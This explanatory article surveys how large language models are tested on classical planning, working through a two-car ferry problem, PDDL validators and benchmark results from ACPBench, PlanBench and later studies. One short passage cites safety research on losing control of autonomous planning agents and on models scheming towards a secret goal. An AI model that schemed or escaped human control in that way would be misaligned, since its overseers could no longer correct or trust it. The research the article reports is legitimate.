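# Testing whether language models can plan: why reaching the goal is weak evidence, and how planning is split into atomic reasoning tasks

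## States, actions and plans: the background

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Typical problems include delivering parcels with a fixed fleet of vans and stacking blocks in a required order. The field is decades older than today's chatbots and has its own notation, competitions and software. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving its problems to large language models, the text-trained systems behind those chatbots, to test whether they could plan.

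Most of these tests are end-to-end. The model gets a whole problem, and only the final plan or outcome counts. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) objected that an agent may reach a goal without planning, and that a plan is hard to grade when several would work. Their *ACPBench*, a set of test questions from IBM Research, asks about one reasoning skill at a time instead. Both approaches use the same small formal model of the world.

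### Facts, states and actions

The model goes back to STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at SRI International in 1971. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a harder sequel to ACPBench, summarizes the model in two paragraphs.

A *fact* is a basic statement about the world that is either true or false, such as "the ferry is at l0". A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Any fact missing from the set is false, so a state cannot represent a fact as unknown.

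An *action* consists of three sets of facts. Its *preconditions* are the facts it needs, its *add effects* are the facts it makes true, and its *delete effects* are the facts it makes false. An action is *applicable* in a state if all its preconditions belong to that state. Carrying out an applicable action *a* in a state *s* produces the next state *s′* by a single rule:

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

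The next state is the current state minus the facts the action deletes, plus the facts it adds. All other facts stay the same, so a description of loading one car doesn't need to mention that the other cars stay where they are.

A *planning problem* consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a *goal*, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end. The goal usually specifies only part of the final state.

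An *executable sequence* is a list of actions, each of which is applicable when its turn comes. A *valid plan* is an executable sequence that ends in a state where the goal holds. An *optimal plan* is a valid plan with the fewest actions, and the number of actions in an optimal plan from a state *s* is the *distance to the goal*, written h\*(s). Some versions give actions different costs and look for the plan with the lowest total, but here every action counts as one. Kokel and colleagues call a sequence a "plan" only if it is valid, whereas others call any list of actions a plan and then ask whether it is valid.

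This model of planning assumes that every action has exactly one outcome, that the planner knows the whole state, and that nothing changes unless an action changes it. Kokel and colleagues list these assumptions among the limits of their benchmark. Success on such problems is therefore only indirect evidence about tasks that involve chance, hidden information or other people.

### A ferry and two cars

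A domain is a type of planning problem with its own kinds of object and action, and the ferry is one of the standard domains. The version used from here on has two places, l0 and l1, and two cars, c0 and c1. The ferry carries one car at a time. It starts at l0 with c1 aboard, and c0 is also at l0. The same situation appears in a sample prompt in *ACPBench*. The goal is to have both cars at l1.

Three kinds of action are available:

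| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail from X to Y | ferry at X | ferry at Y | ferry at X |
| Board car C at X | C at X; ferry at X; ferry empty | C aboard | C at X; ferry empty |
| Debark car C at X | C aboard; ferry at X | C at X; ferry empty | C aboard |

Filling in the names gives ten concrete actions: two ways to sail, four ways to board and four ways to debark. The count leaves out sailing to the place where the ferry already is, which the formal description rules out with an extra precondition that the two places differ.

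Nine facts can change. Two give the ferry's position, one records that it is empty, two record which car is aboard, and four place each car at l0 or l1. These facts can be combined in 2⁹ = 512 ways, but most combinations are impossible, such as a ferry in two places at once. Only 16 states are reachable from the starting state. The ferry is at one of two places, and for each place there are four arrangements with both cars ashore and four with one car aboard. The goal holds in two of the 16, since the ferry may finish on either side.

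The only optimal plan has six actions:

| Step | Action | Facts true afterwards | h\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | ferry at l0; c1 aboard; c0 at l0 | 6 |
| 1 | Sail from l0 to l1 | ferry at l1; c1 aboard; c0 at l0 | 5 |
| 2 | Debark c1 at l1 | ferry at l1; ferry empty; c1 at l1; c0 at l0 | 4 |
| 3 | Sail from l1 to l0 | ferry at l0; ferry empty; c1 at l1; c0 at l0 | 3 |
| 4 | Board c0 at l0 | ferry at l0; c0 aboard; c1 at l1 | 2 |
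| 5 | Sail from l0 to l1 | ferry at l1; c0 aboard; c1 at l1 | 1 |
| 6 | Debark c0 at l1 | ferry at l1; ferry empty; c0 at l1; c1 at l1 | 0 |

Step 2 shows the transition rule at work. Debarking c1 at l1 requires that c1 be aboard and the ferry be at l1, and both facts hold after step 1. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Current state: {ferry at l1, c1 aboard, c0 at l0}
- Without the deleted fact, "c1 aboard": {ferry at l1, c0 at l0}
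- With the added facts, "c1 at l1" and "ferry empty": {ferry at l1, c0 at l0, c1 at l1, ferry empty}

The fact that the ferry is empty is easy to overlook because people don't usually think of it as an effect of debarking a car. Without this fact, step 4 is impossible, since boarding c0 requires an empty ferry.

No plan can have fewer than six actions. Both cars must debark at l1, which takes two actions, and c0 must board, which takes one. The ferry must sail to l1 with c1, return, and sail to l1 again with c0, which takes three more. A six-action plan can therefore include only one boarding, so c1 must stay aboard until l1, which fixes the order of the other actions.

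A valid plan can be arbitrarily long, because the ferry can always make a pointless round trip first. "Sail to l1, debark c1" is executable but leaves c0 behind, so it is not a valid plan. A sequence that begins by boarding c0 is not even executable, because c1 is still on the ferry.

### PDDL, planners and validators

Planning researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that entrants to a planning competition could all work on the same problems. In PDDL, a domain file defines the kinds of object, the possible facts and the actions, and a task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. The preconditions for boarding, for example, are written `(and (at ?car ?loc) (at-ferry ?loc) (empty-ferry))`, where `?car` and `?loc` are blanks to fill with a car and a place. The same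 ferry domain file can be used for problems with different numbers of cars.

A *classical planner* is a program that takes these two files and searches for a valid plan. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a well-known one, Fast Downward, which won the main classical track of the 2004 International Planning Competition. It searches forward from the starting state. It works out which actions are applicable and which states they lead to, then does the same from those states until it reaches one where the goal holds.

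A program could visit all 16 states of the two-car ferry problem, but this quickly becomes impractical as cars are added. With two places and *n* cars there are 2ⁿ(*n* + 2) reachable states, and *ACPBench Hard* includes ferry questions with 20 cars, which makes about 23 million. Planners therefore use a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, and explore the promising states first. The true distance h\* would be the perfect heuristic, but computing it amounts to solving the problem optimally. Even deciding whether any valid plan exists is PSPACE-hard in general, as Tom Bylander showed in 1994, so no known method is fast on every problem, although good planners are fast on many of the problems people care about.

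Checking a plan is far easier than finding one. A *validator* is a program that runs a plan against the formal model, one action at a time, and reports whether it is valid. Howey, Long and Fox built the standard validator, VAL, for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand of the competitors' plans (*VAL*, 2004). VAL uses the criterion given above, that the plan must be executable and the goal must hold in the final state. It also suggests how to repair a flawed plan. If a ferry plan began by boarding c0, a validator would stop at the first action because the ferry is not empty.

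A verdict of "valid" does not show whether a shorter plan exists, and it is only as reliable as the formal model. If the PDDL file omits the rule that the ferry holds one car, the validator will approve plans that the real ferry could not carry out.

### Setting the problem to a language model

Most of the tests discussed here translate the formal problem into ordinary prose, because a language model, unlike a classical planner, doesn't need PDDL. They keep the PDDL for checking the answers. *ACPBench* describes the starting state above as "Currently, the ferry is at l0, with the car c1 on board." A few sentences before this description explain what ferries do, including that they can carry only one car at a time, and the question follows it.

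PDDL problems have to be translated into prose, and a careless translation would test how well a model interprets unclear wording instead of how well it plans. Kokel and colleagues tried having language models produce the templates, found that these needed substantial correction, and had five researchers write them by hand. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, to turn each PDDL problem into two texts, one explaining the rules of the domain and the other describing the particular objects, starting situation and goal. They then checked the texts against the source files by hand. The models under test never saw the PDDL, which was used to determine whether each action was applicable and whether the goal was reached.

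Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, skipped the translation and gave models the PDDL files directly, along with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common pitfalls. They ran every resulting plan through VAL.

The choice between prose and PDDL affects scores. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese language model, the same questions in three forms. Averaged over eight kinds of question, it answered 39% correctly from prose alone, about 45% from PDDL alone and 47% from both together. So some of this model's errors on prose tests may come from the prose rather than from weak reasoning. The paper adds that anyone who already has the PDDL files may do better to run a conventional planner. The interesting case in practice is therefore a problem described only in words.

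### Who asks whether language models can plan

Much of the interest in whether language models can plan comes from people who build or study *agents*, systems in which a language model takes many steps on its own and uses software tools. Kokel and colleagues began their benchmark because developers were giving such agents work that requires planning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, call planning a core skill of agents, and they favour testing it with formal puzzles because a program can generate them, vary their difficulty and check the answers. Safety researchers worry about the same ability. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) connects systems that plan and pursue long-range objectives under little supervision with the risk that people lose control of them and cannot easily regain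 it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) raises the concern that models might scheme by working towards a secret goal. Its experiments on the Qwen-3 family of models found early signs of internal planning that grew with model size. However, "planning" there means settling on a later word before writing it, which is much simpler than working out how to get two cars across the water.

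## Does reaching the goal show that an agent can plan?

Kokel and colleagues' first objection to end-to-end tests, made in a single sentence, is that an agent that reaches a goal may still be unable to plan.

1. An agent has reached its goal.
2. An agent can reach a goal by means other than planning.
3. Therefore, reaching the goal does not show that this agent can plan.

The conclusion follows, but it is a modest one. It denies that success is proof, and almost no observation of behaviour amounts to proof. A tester would rather know how far a success should raise confidence that the agent plans. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer as a ratio:

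odds after the success = odds before it × P(success if the agent plans) / P(success if it does not)

If an agent that cannot plan would succeed almost as often as one that can, the ratio is close to 1 and success is almost no evidence of planning. The harder the particular test is to pass without planning, the larger the ratio and the stronger the evidence.

### Two readings of "planning"

The argument also depends on the definition of planning. On a behavioural definition, an agent can plan if it reliably produces valid plans for some class of problems, whatever its internal process. The "other means" of reaching the goal then include only methods that would not keep working on new problems, such as luck. A long run of successes on varied problems would be enough to show that the agent can plan, and the argument would only be a reason not to rely on small samples.

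A stricter reading defines planning by the process an agent uses. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. On this reading, an agent could solve every problem in a class and still not be planning. Kokel and colleagues don't say which reading they intend, but their objection is much stronger under the strict one.

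Bush and colleagues also showed what evidence for the strict reading could look like. They studied a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from 250 million moves of practice and had no built-in simulator of the puzzle. It already behaved somewhat like a planner, since it solved more puzzles when the researchers gave it extra computing time by making it stand still for the first five steps.

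They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, the probes predicted which direction the player would next step onto it from and which direction the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only a picture of the board. Across the whole grid, their predictions formed connected routes that led boxes to targets.

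The researchers then followed these routes as they formed. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some puzzles, a longer route that worked replaced an obvious one that was blocked. During the idle steps at the start, the routes became steadily better predictions of what the player later did.

Finally, they built puzzles with a short and a long route to the solution. The network normally took the short one. They added vectors to its internal activity that marked the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as chosen. When the change concerned the player's path, the network solved the puzzle by the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered, compared with 28 to 34% for random vectors of similar size. When it concerned a box's path, the figures were 56 to 81% and 4 to 32%.

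This is good evidence that the routes influence what the network does, because it comes from an intervention. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, and comes mainly from individual puzzles where a better route replaced a poor one. Evaluation matters here because it separates planning from merely storing a route. The method also requires access to the network's internals and a good guess about which concepts to look for. That guess is easier to make on a grid than it would be for a language model that answers questions about lorries or hospital beds.

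### Ferrying cars without a plan

Successes in the ferry problem can vary greatly in value. An agent that picks at random among the applicable actions and stops once both cars are at l1 always reaches the goal eventually, because it can undo every ferry action. But it needs 54 actions on average, while the optimal plan takes 6.

This figure can be calculated by hand. If the two cars are treated as interchangeable, the 16 reachable states can be ordered by their distance to the goal, from 8 (both cars at l0 and the empty ferry at l1) down to 0. The agent starts at distance 6. At every distance from 6 to 1 it has two applicable actions, one that brings it a step closer and one that takes it a step back. Because of the steps back, getting from distance 6 to distance 5 takes 4 actions on average. Each later reduction in distance takes 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 actions in turn, for a total of 54.

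Most tests limit the number of actions. With a limit of 20, the random agent succeeds in about 24% of runs, so a success is only about four times as likely from a perfect planner as from the random agent. With a limit of 6, the random agent succeeds on average once in 64 runs. Repeated successes are stronger evidence. Ten successes in ten separate runs with the 20-action limit are more than a million times as likely from a perfect planner. Success on a larger problem is also stronger evidence. With 20 cars, a random agent would need more than three million actions on average even if it started one action short of the goal, whereas 78 actions are enough to deliver all 20 when one is already aboard and the rest are at l0.

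Repetition and size do nothing against an agent that follows a fixed rule, such as "deliver the car aboard, then fetch the next":

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| Car aboard, ferry at l0 | Sail to l1 |
| Car aboard, ferry at l1 | Debark the car |
| Ferry empty at l1, a car still at l0 | Sail to l0 |
| Ferry empty at l0, a car there | Board a car |

The rule gives the optimal plan for two cars or 20, from any starting state, if the goal is to have every car at l1. An agent that follows it doesn't predict or compare anything, since the person who wrote the rule did the planning. Bayes' ratio is exactly 1 here because the rule succeeds whenever a planner does. On the behavioural reading, a four-line program can plan for this class of problem, which many people will take as a reason to prefer the strict reading.

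The rule can fail when the goal changes. If c1 should end at l0 and c0 at l1, four actions are enough: debark c1, board c0, sail and debark c0. The rule would instead carry both cars to l1. In generalized planning, the subject of *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), researchers look for rules that solve a whole family of problems. An agent can apply such a rule without planning, although finding it may take a great deal of planning.

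An agent may instead have memorised the six actions of the optimal plan. It will solve this problem but fail when the starting state changes. If c1 begins on the shore instead of on the ferry, the second action, debarking c1, is not applicable. Testing on new problems is therefore a good way to detect memorised plans, but it does not detect an agent that follows the fixed rule.

Trial and error with feedback is harder to classify. An agent can try an action, look at the result, remember it, and turn back whenever it reaches a state it has already visited. In the two-car problem, this method covers all 16 states in at most 32 actions, and the agent never has to predict what an action will do. The method fails where mistakes are permanent, as in Sokoban, and under the rules of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, who end a run at the first inapplicable action. It is also impossible in a test that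 requires the whole plan at once, with no feedback. A language model can still try out sequences in its written reasoning before it answers, but then it has to work out the results itself, which comes close to planning even in the strict sense.

Some plans appear to reach the goal only because they include an invalid action. In the plan "sail to l1, debark c1, debark c0", the last action is impossible because c0 is still on the shore at l0. A validator catches every such error, but a checker that applied the action's effects anyway would find both cars at l1 and declare the goal reached. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) notes that language models occasionally produce such plans, so it reports separately how often a model's plan ends at the goal and how often the plan is free of invalid actions.

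### Good planners that fail

An agent that misses the goal may still have planned well. The ferry's ramp may jam, or the agent may run out of time or write a correct action in a format that the test software can't read.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured something close to this by giving the same models the same tasks in two settings. In one, the model wrote a complete plan in advance. In the other, it acted step by step and could ask about the current state at any time. All four models did worse when they acted step by step. GPT-4o, the best of them, solved 31 of 40 solvable tasks when it planned in advance and 16 when it acted. The paper includes a proof that the setting itself did not cause the drop, because an agent could always have requested the full description, written the same plan privately and carried it out within its allowance of steps.

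The agents rarely did this. Only about 7% of their actions came after a fresh look at the state, and inapplicable actions ended about two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks. The agents mostly had no complete plan to execute, so these are not purely cases of a sound plan failing in execution. Still, they show that a score for acting can badly understate how well the same model can plan. The researchers deliberately chose older models without long reasoning, so the gap may be a different size in current ones.

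### Recall and renaming

The most serious rival explanation for a language model's success is that it memorised material from its enormous training text. A model asked to plan a trip may produce a good itinerary because it was trained on thousands of them. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) designed *PlanBench* to address this problem. It uses the formal domains of the planning competitions, states the rules in every prompt, and checks the answers with a validator.

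The main test domain was Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to build stacks in a given order. The problems were small, with at most five blocks. GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 206 of 600 problems (34%), and InstructGPT-3, an older model, for 7%. In an early version of the work, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a preliminary group of human participants solved 78%.

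PlanBench also tests directly whether a model can copy a fixed rule. The model sees plans generated by a short program with loops and must extend the pattern to a new problem. In 2023, GPT-4 succeeded in only 28% of cases.

To separate planning from recall, Valmeekam and colleagues also *obfuscated* their domains. They replaced the meaningful names of objects, facts and actions with misleading words or random strings and left the structure unchanged. The names make no difference to a classical planner, but a language model can use what it has learned about stacking when an action is called "stack" and not when its name is a random string.

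In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview became the first model to do well on these tests. It solved 587 of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 and took about a quarter of a second on each, compared with 40 seconds for o1-preview. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview's score fell from 98% to 53% when misleading words replaced the ordinary names, and to 37% when random strings did. Earlier models had solved at most a few percent of the problems with misleading words and none with random strings. On another 110, larger problems, o1-preview's score fell quickly even with ordinary names.

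Since then PlanBench has become too easy for at least some models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini-3-flash problems from four PlanBench sets, two of them obfuscated, without a planner. It scored between 97% and 99% on each set. GPT-5.4 scored between 7% and 49%, which is puzzling because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. A language model graded the answers by comparing each one with a reference solution. This is less reliable than using a validator when several plans are valid, so the low scores are weak evidence about GPT-5.4. The high scores for Gemini-3-flash don't prove much about planning in general either, because the problems are small and the benchmark has been public for years.

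*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) isolated the effect of obfuscation in Blocksworld by renaming the words for facts a few at a time while keeping each problem's states and optimal plans the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with all the words renamed, so the names affected performance.

A lower score on renamed problems does not show that the model had been reciting, because names also help a reader understand rules and keep track of them. People would surely make more mistakes too if "ferry" became a random string. Reasoning models can often compensate with extra work. The open model QwQ-32B typically needs 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning to solve a renamed Blocksworld problem, far more than for an ordinary one, according to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026). A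 score that does not fall after renaming is more informative, because the model cannot have relied on the meanings of the words.

### Twelve domains, one small model

Testing a model on a domain it has never practised is a better way to check for recall. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model, on 40,000 examples from ten competition domains. Each example contained the rules, a problem and a valid plan. They then tested the model on 1,000 new problems from the same domains and used VAL to check the answers.

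The model gave valid plans for 82.9% of the problems, and for 99% of those in Ferry, one of the ten domains. But it produced no valid plans for 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

The test problems from the ten familiar domains were new, so the model had not simply memorised their plans. Its skill was somewhere between a memorised plan and a general ability, much like the ferry rule. The failures on Rover and Briefcase seem to fit this description. The plans were mostly well formed and seldom broke preconditions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

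The researchers then varied the training. In one version they renamed everything, with different names in each example. The average fell to 71.4%, with Maintenance dropping from 98% to 0% but Blocksworld rising from 90% to 100%. In another version they removed step numbers and brackets from the plans without changing the actions, and Blocksworld fell from 90% to 4%. A third version rewarded the model whenever VAL accepted its plan. None of these versions solved any problem in the two unseen domains.

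An end-to-end test restricted to the ten domains would have made this model look like a competent planner, which clearly demonstrates Kokel and colleagues' point. It is unclear how far the result extends, because Belcamino and colleagues tested a single model of 1.7 billion parameters on two unseen domains, with one run each. They suggest that larger models or more varied training might improve transfer, and the large commercial models differ in both size and training.

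### New problems with up to 477 blocks

Corrêa and colleagues offer the strongest reply to the argument, with an experiment that closes most of the loopholes described so far. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the answers. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. Each model had one attempt per problem, without tools, and a problem counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. They also ran three leading classical planners, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem, and repeated the experiment with random strings in place of all names.

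| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu or DecStar, each of which had won a track of the 2023 competition. GPT-5 solved one more problem than LAMA, the planner that earlier studies usually used as a baseline. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for a problem about lifts and passengers. The plans did not have to be the shortest possible, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners remain far ahead when they do.

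When random strings replaced the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems, a drop of about 6%. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer and DeepSeek-R1 about 40% fewer. The researchers found in Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text that it often worked out the domain from the structure alone. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile (robots that paint a floor), Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. In the four domains it recognised, it may therefore have used methods described in its training data.

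The language models needed far more computing resources than the planners. The planners run on a single processor core and typically solve a problem in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Resource use matters when choosing a tool, but it has little bearing on whether the models can plan, except that some failures may come from the token limit rather than from poor planning.

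### Which explanations survive

Testing models on new, large problems and checking their plans with a validator rules out several explanations for success other than planning. A random agent would not find a valid 200-step plan in a single attempt. The models could not have memorized plans for problems that did not exist when they were trained. VAL would reject any plan with impossible steps, and the models had no feedback that would allow trial and error in the world. Word associations explain little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success, though they may explain more of GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's.

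A model may still be recalling a familiar domain, but the results give little evidence of it. If recognition had helped Gemini 3.1 Pro much, it would probably have held up better under renaming in the four domains it recognised. Instead, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in those four domains and from 141 to 134 in the other four. However, a model may draw on something it has read without mentioning it in its reasoning text, and all eight domains come from a public competition, so none was truly unfamiliar. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote two new domains, about server loads and hospital beds, and found them no harder overall for the older models they tested than the classic ones, but the problems in that study were much smaller.

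Fixed rules are the explanation that best fits the evidence. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This takes at most four actions per block, works for any number of blocks and involves no search. Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu also comes from two domains with highly repetitive plans, Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) and Spanner (spanners for tightening nuts). Gemini solved 36 more problems than Maidu in these two domains, but in the other six together it solved 156 to Maidu's 181.

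Sokoban is the best counterexample, since no simple rule solves it in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems, and 14 or 15 with random strings. However, the problems had from one to 78 boxes, and the ones it solved may have been the easier ones.

Newer models reach the goal even more reliably, but it is still unclear whether this shows that they can plan. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) gave models four-by-four boards of numbered tiles with one blank space, some with blocked cells, and asked for a complete shortest solution in one response, without tools. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each reached the goal in all 960 trials where the shortest solution was 10 to 40 moves long. However, only 27%, 24% and 10% of their respective solutions were the shortest possible.

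On a harder set, with shortest solutions of 50 or 60 moves, the three models again reached the goal every time but used 71 to 99 extra moves on average. One would expect roughly this many from a safe routine, such as placing the tiles row by row. Cheng and Ling did not test whether the models used such a routine, and a search that stops at the first workable solution would give similar results.

Whether a rule counts against a model depends on where the rule came from. If the model learned it in training, as Belcamino and colleagues' small model seems to have done, its success is weak evidence of how it would do in domains it has not seen. If the model read an unfamiliar set of rules and worked out a method that solves every problem in the domain, it did something that planning researchers regard as harder than finding a single plan. The final plan looks the same in both cases. To tell them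 apart, a tester would need large problems in newly invented domains, preferably ones that no simple rule can solve. On the strict reading, the tester would also need evidence about the process, such as Bush and colleagues obtained from their Sokoban network.

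## Judging a plan when many plans are valid

Kokel and colleagues' second objection to end-to-end tests was that a plan is hard to grade when several would work. A planning problem usually has many right answers, but the answer key may include only one, so a program can't reliably grade a plan by comparing it with the key, as it can with a sum.

Even the ferry problem with two cars has more valid plans than one might expect:

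| Actions in the plan | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 69 |

The seven-action plan is the optimal plan followed by a trip back to l0 with an empty ferry. Of the ten plans with eight actions, nine are the optimal plan plus one wasted action and another that undoes it. The tenth takes the cars across in the other order: debark c1 at l0, board c0, sail, debark c0, sail back, board c1, sail, debark c1. There are 91 valid plans of up to ten actions, and there is no upper limit on length. A grader that compares each answer with one stored plan would mark 90 of the 91 wrong.

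The argument that those 90 should fail for wasting actions works here only because the shortest plan happens to be unique. In the version with 20 cars and one already aboard, the other 19 can cross in any order, so there are 19! optimal plans, or about 120 quadrillion.

### Comparing an answer with a stored plan

Exact matching is a poor way to grade such problems, but some benchmarks still rely on a single stored answer. La Malfa and colleagues examined Natural Plan, a Google benchmark of scheduling and travel problems in plain language, after models did unexpectedly badly on parts of it. Some of its calendar problems have several valid solutions but only one labelled answer. In the trip problems, the stored answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only for the city of departure. GPT-5.4 scored 5% on the trip problems and Gemini-3-flash scored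 98%. They don't measure how much of this gap comes from the counting rule, but a gap this large between two strong models probably has more to do with the rule than with planning.

A more forgiving grader gives credit for overlap with the stored plan. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, measured the longest unbroken run of actions that a model's plan shares with a reference plan. Used as a grade, this measure can rank plans in the wrong order. Suppose an answer to the ferry problem leaves out step 2 of the optimal plan, debarking c1. The ferry sails to l1 and back, and the plan fails when it tries to board c0, because c1 is still aboard. The ferry is then back where it started, six actions from the goal. Yet this answer shares an unbroken run of four actions with the stored plan, while the valid eight-action plan that takes c0 across first shares a run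 of only three.

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn used overlap as a training reward rather than a final grade, because a reward of 1 for a valid plan and 0 for anything else gives a model almost no feedback while most of its plans fail. This reward worked better than the other methods they tried, raising the share of valid plans by 7% and of executable ones by 9% on longer problems. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) uses closeness to a valid plan to diagnose failures, since a success rate doesn't show how close a failed plan was. The distance to the goal from the point where a plan breaks down is a safer guide than overlap. For the broken ferry plan, that distance would have been six, which means it made no progress.

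### Running every action

A validator doesn't need a stored plan. It runs the answer against the formal model as follows:

1. Set the current state to the starting state.
2. Take the next action. If one of its preconditions is missing from the current state, stop and report the step and the missing facts.
3. Otherwise, update the state with the action's effects and go back to step 2.
4. When no actions are left, check that every goal fact is in the current state. If so, the plan is valid.

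Validating the six-action ferry plan takes 12 look-ups and 15 changes to the set of facts. The 78-action plan for 20 cars takes about 350 such operations. The work grows with the length of the plan. It does not depend on how many states are reachable or how many other valid plans exist, because the validator does not search for them.

A validator therefore accepts all 91 ferry plans and rejects everything else, so Kokel and colleagues' second objection is weak where a formal model exists. This applies to their own benchmark, because they generated all its questions from PDDL files. They could have asked for whole plans and graded them with those files, as Corrêa and colleagues did with their own PDDL files.

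A validator also separates plans that are merely executable from those that are valid. The ten concrete ferry actions can form a million six-action sequences, of which 96 are executable and one is valid. Sailing back and forth three times, for example, breaks no rule but delivers no cars.

Executability alone is a weak standard, since an empty plan always meets it. It is still worth measuring because validity can miss progress on long plans. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn note that a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a model that improved from 90% to 95% per step would still fail nearly every 100-step problem. In their experiments, training a model to write out its reasoning between actions made more plans executable without raising the share of valid ones.

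The validator's report also helps with repairs. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses VAL to find the first action whose preconditions fail, then simulates the plan to find the step where the model's description of the situation first becomes wrong. A correction can then address that step.

A valid plan may still be wasteful, so some researchers also compare its length with that of an optimal plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues divide the optimal length by the actual length, which would give the eight-action ferry plan a score of 6/8, or 0.75. This is a fair measure, but it requires solving the problem optimally first. *Localizing and Correcting Errors* uses the planner Fast Downward to do this. On small problems, the comparison can show how often a model's valid plans are longer than necessary. In *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang,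 Li and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview produced valid plans for 90% of problems in Grippers, where robots carry balls between rooms, and optimal plans for 70%.

### Fifty tasks with a hidden formal model

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues combined a validator with tasks in ordinary prose, and their results show how much a success rate alone leaves out. They wrote ten tasks in each of five domains. Three domains are classics: Blocksworld, Logistics (parcels, lorries and aeroplanes) and Gripper (a robot that carries balls). The other two are the hospital and server domains they invented. In each domain, eight tasks have a solution, with optimal plans of 2 to 63 actions, and two have none. In the classic domains, they replaced the names of objects with random strings.

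They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. For writing a complete plan in advance, they tried six prompting methods, from a plain request to Tree of Thoughts, which builds several partial plans and keeps the most promising. For acting step by step, they tried three agent designs. ReAct alternates a written thought with a single tool call. Reflexion adds a memory of lessons from malformed calls, and the third design adds a critic, a second call to the same model that reviews each proposed action. Every combination ran once on every task, giving 1,200 attempts at planning in advance and 600 at acting step by step.

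GPT-4o had the best result in each setting. It solved 31 of 40 tasks (78%) when it planned in advance with a prompt to reason step by step, and 16 (40%) when it acted with ReAct. These figures are rough because each combination ran each task only once. The reported 95% interval for the 78% is 65 to 90%, and picking the best of 24 combinations tends to overstate how well it performs. Differences between prompting methods were too small to distinguish from chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as the plain request and did worse for three of the four models.

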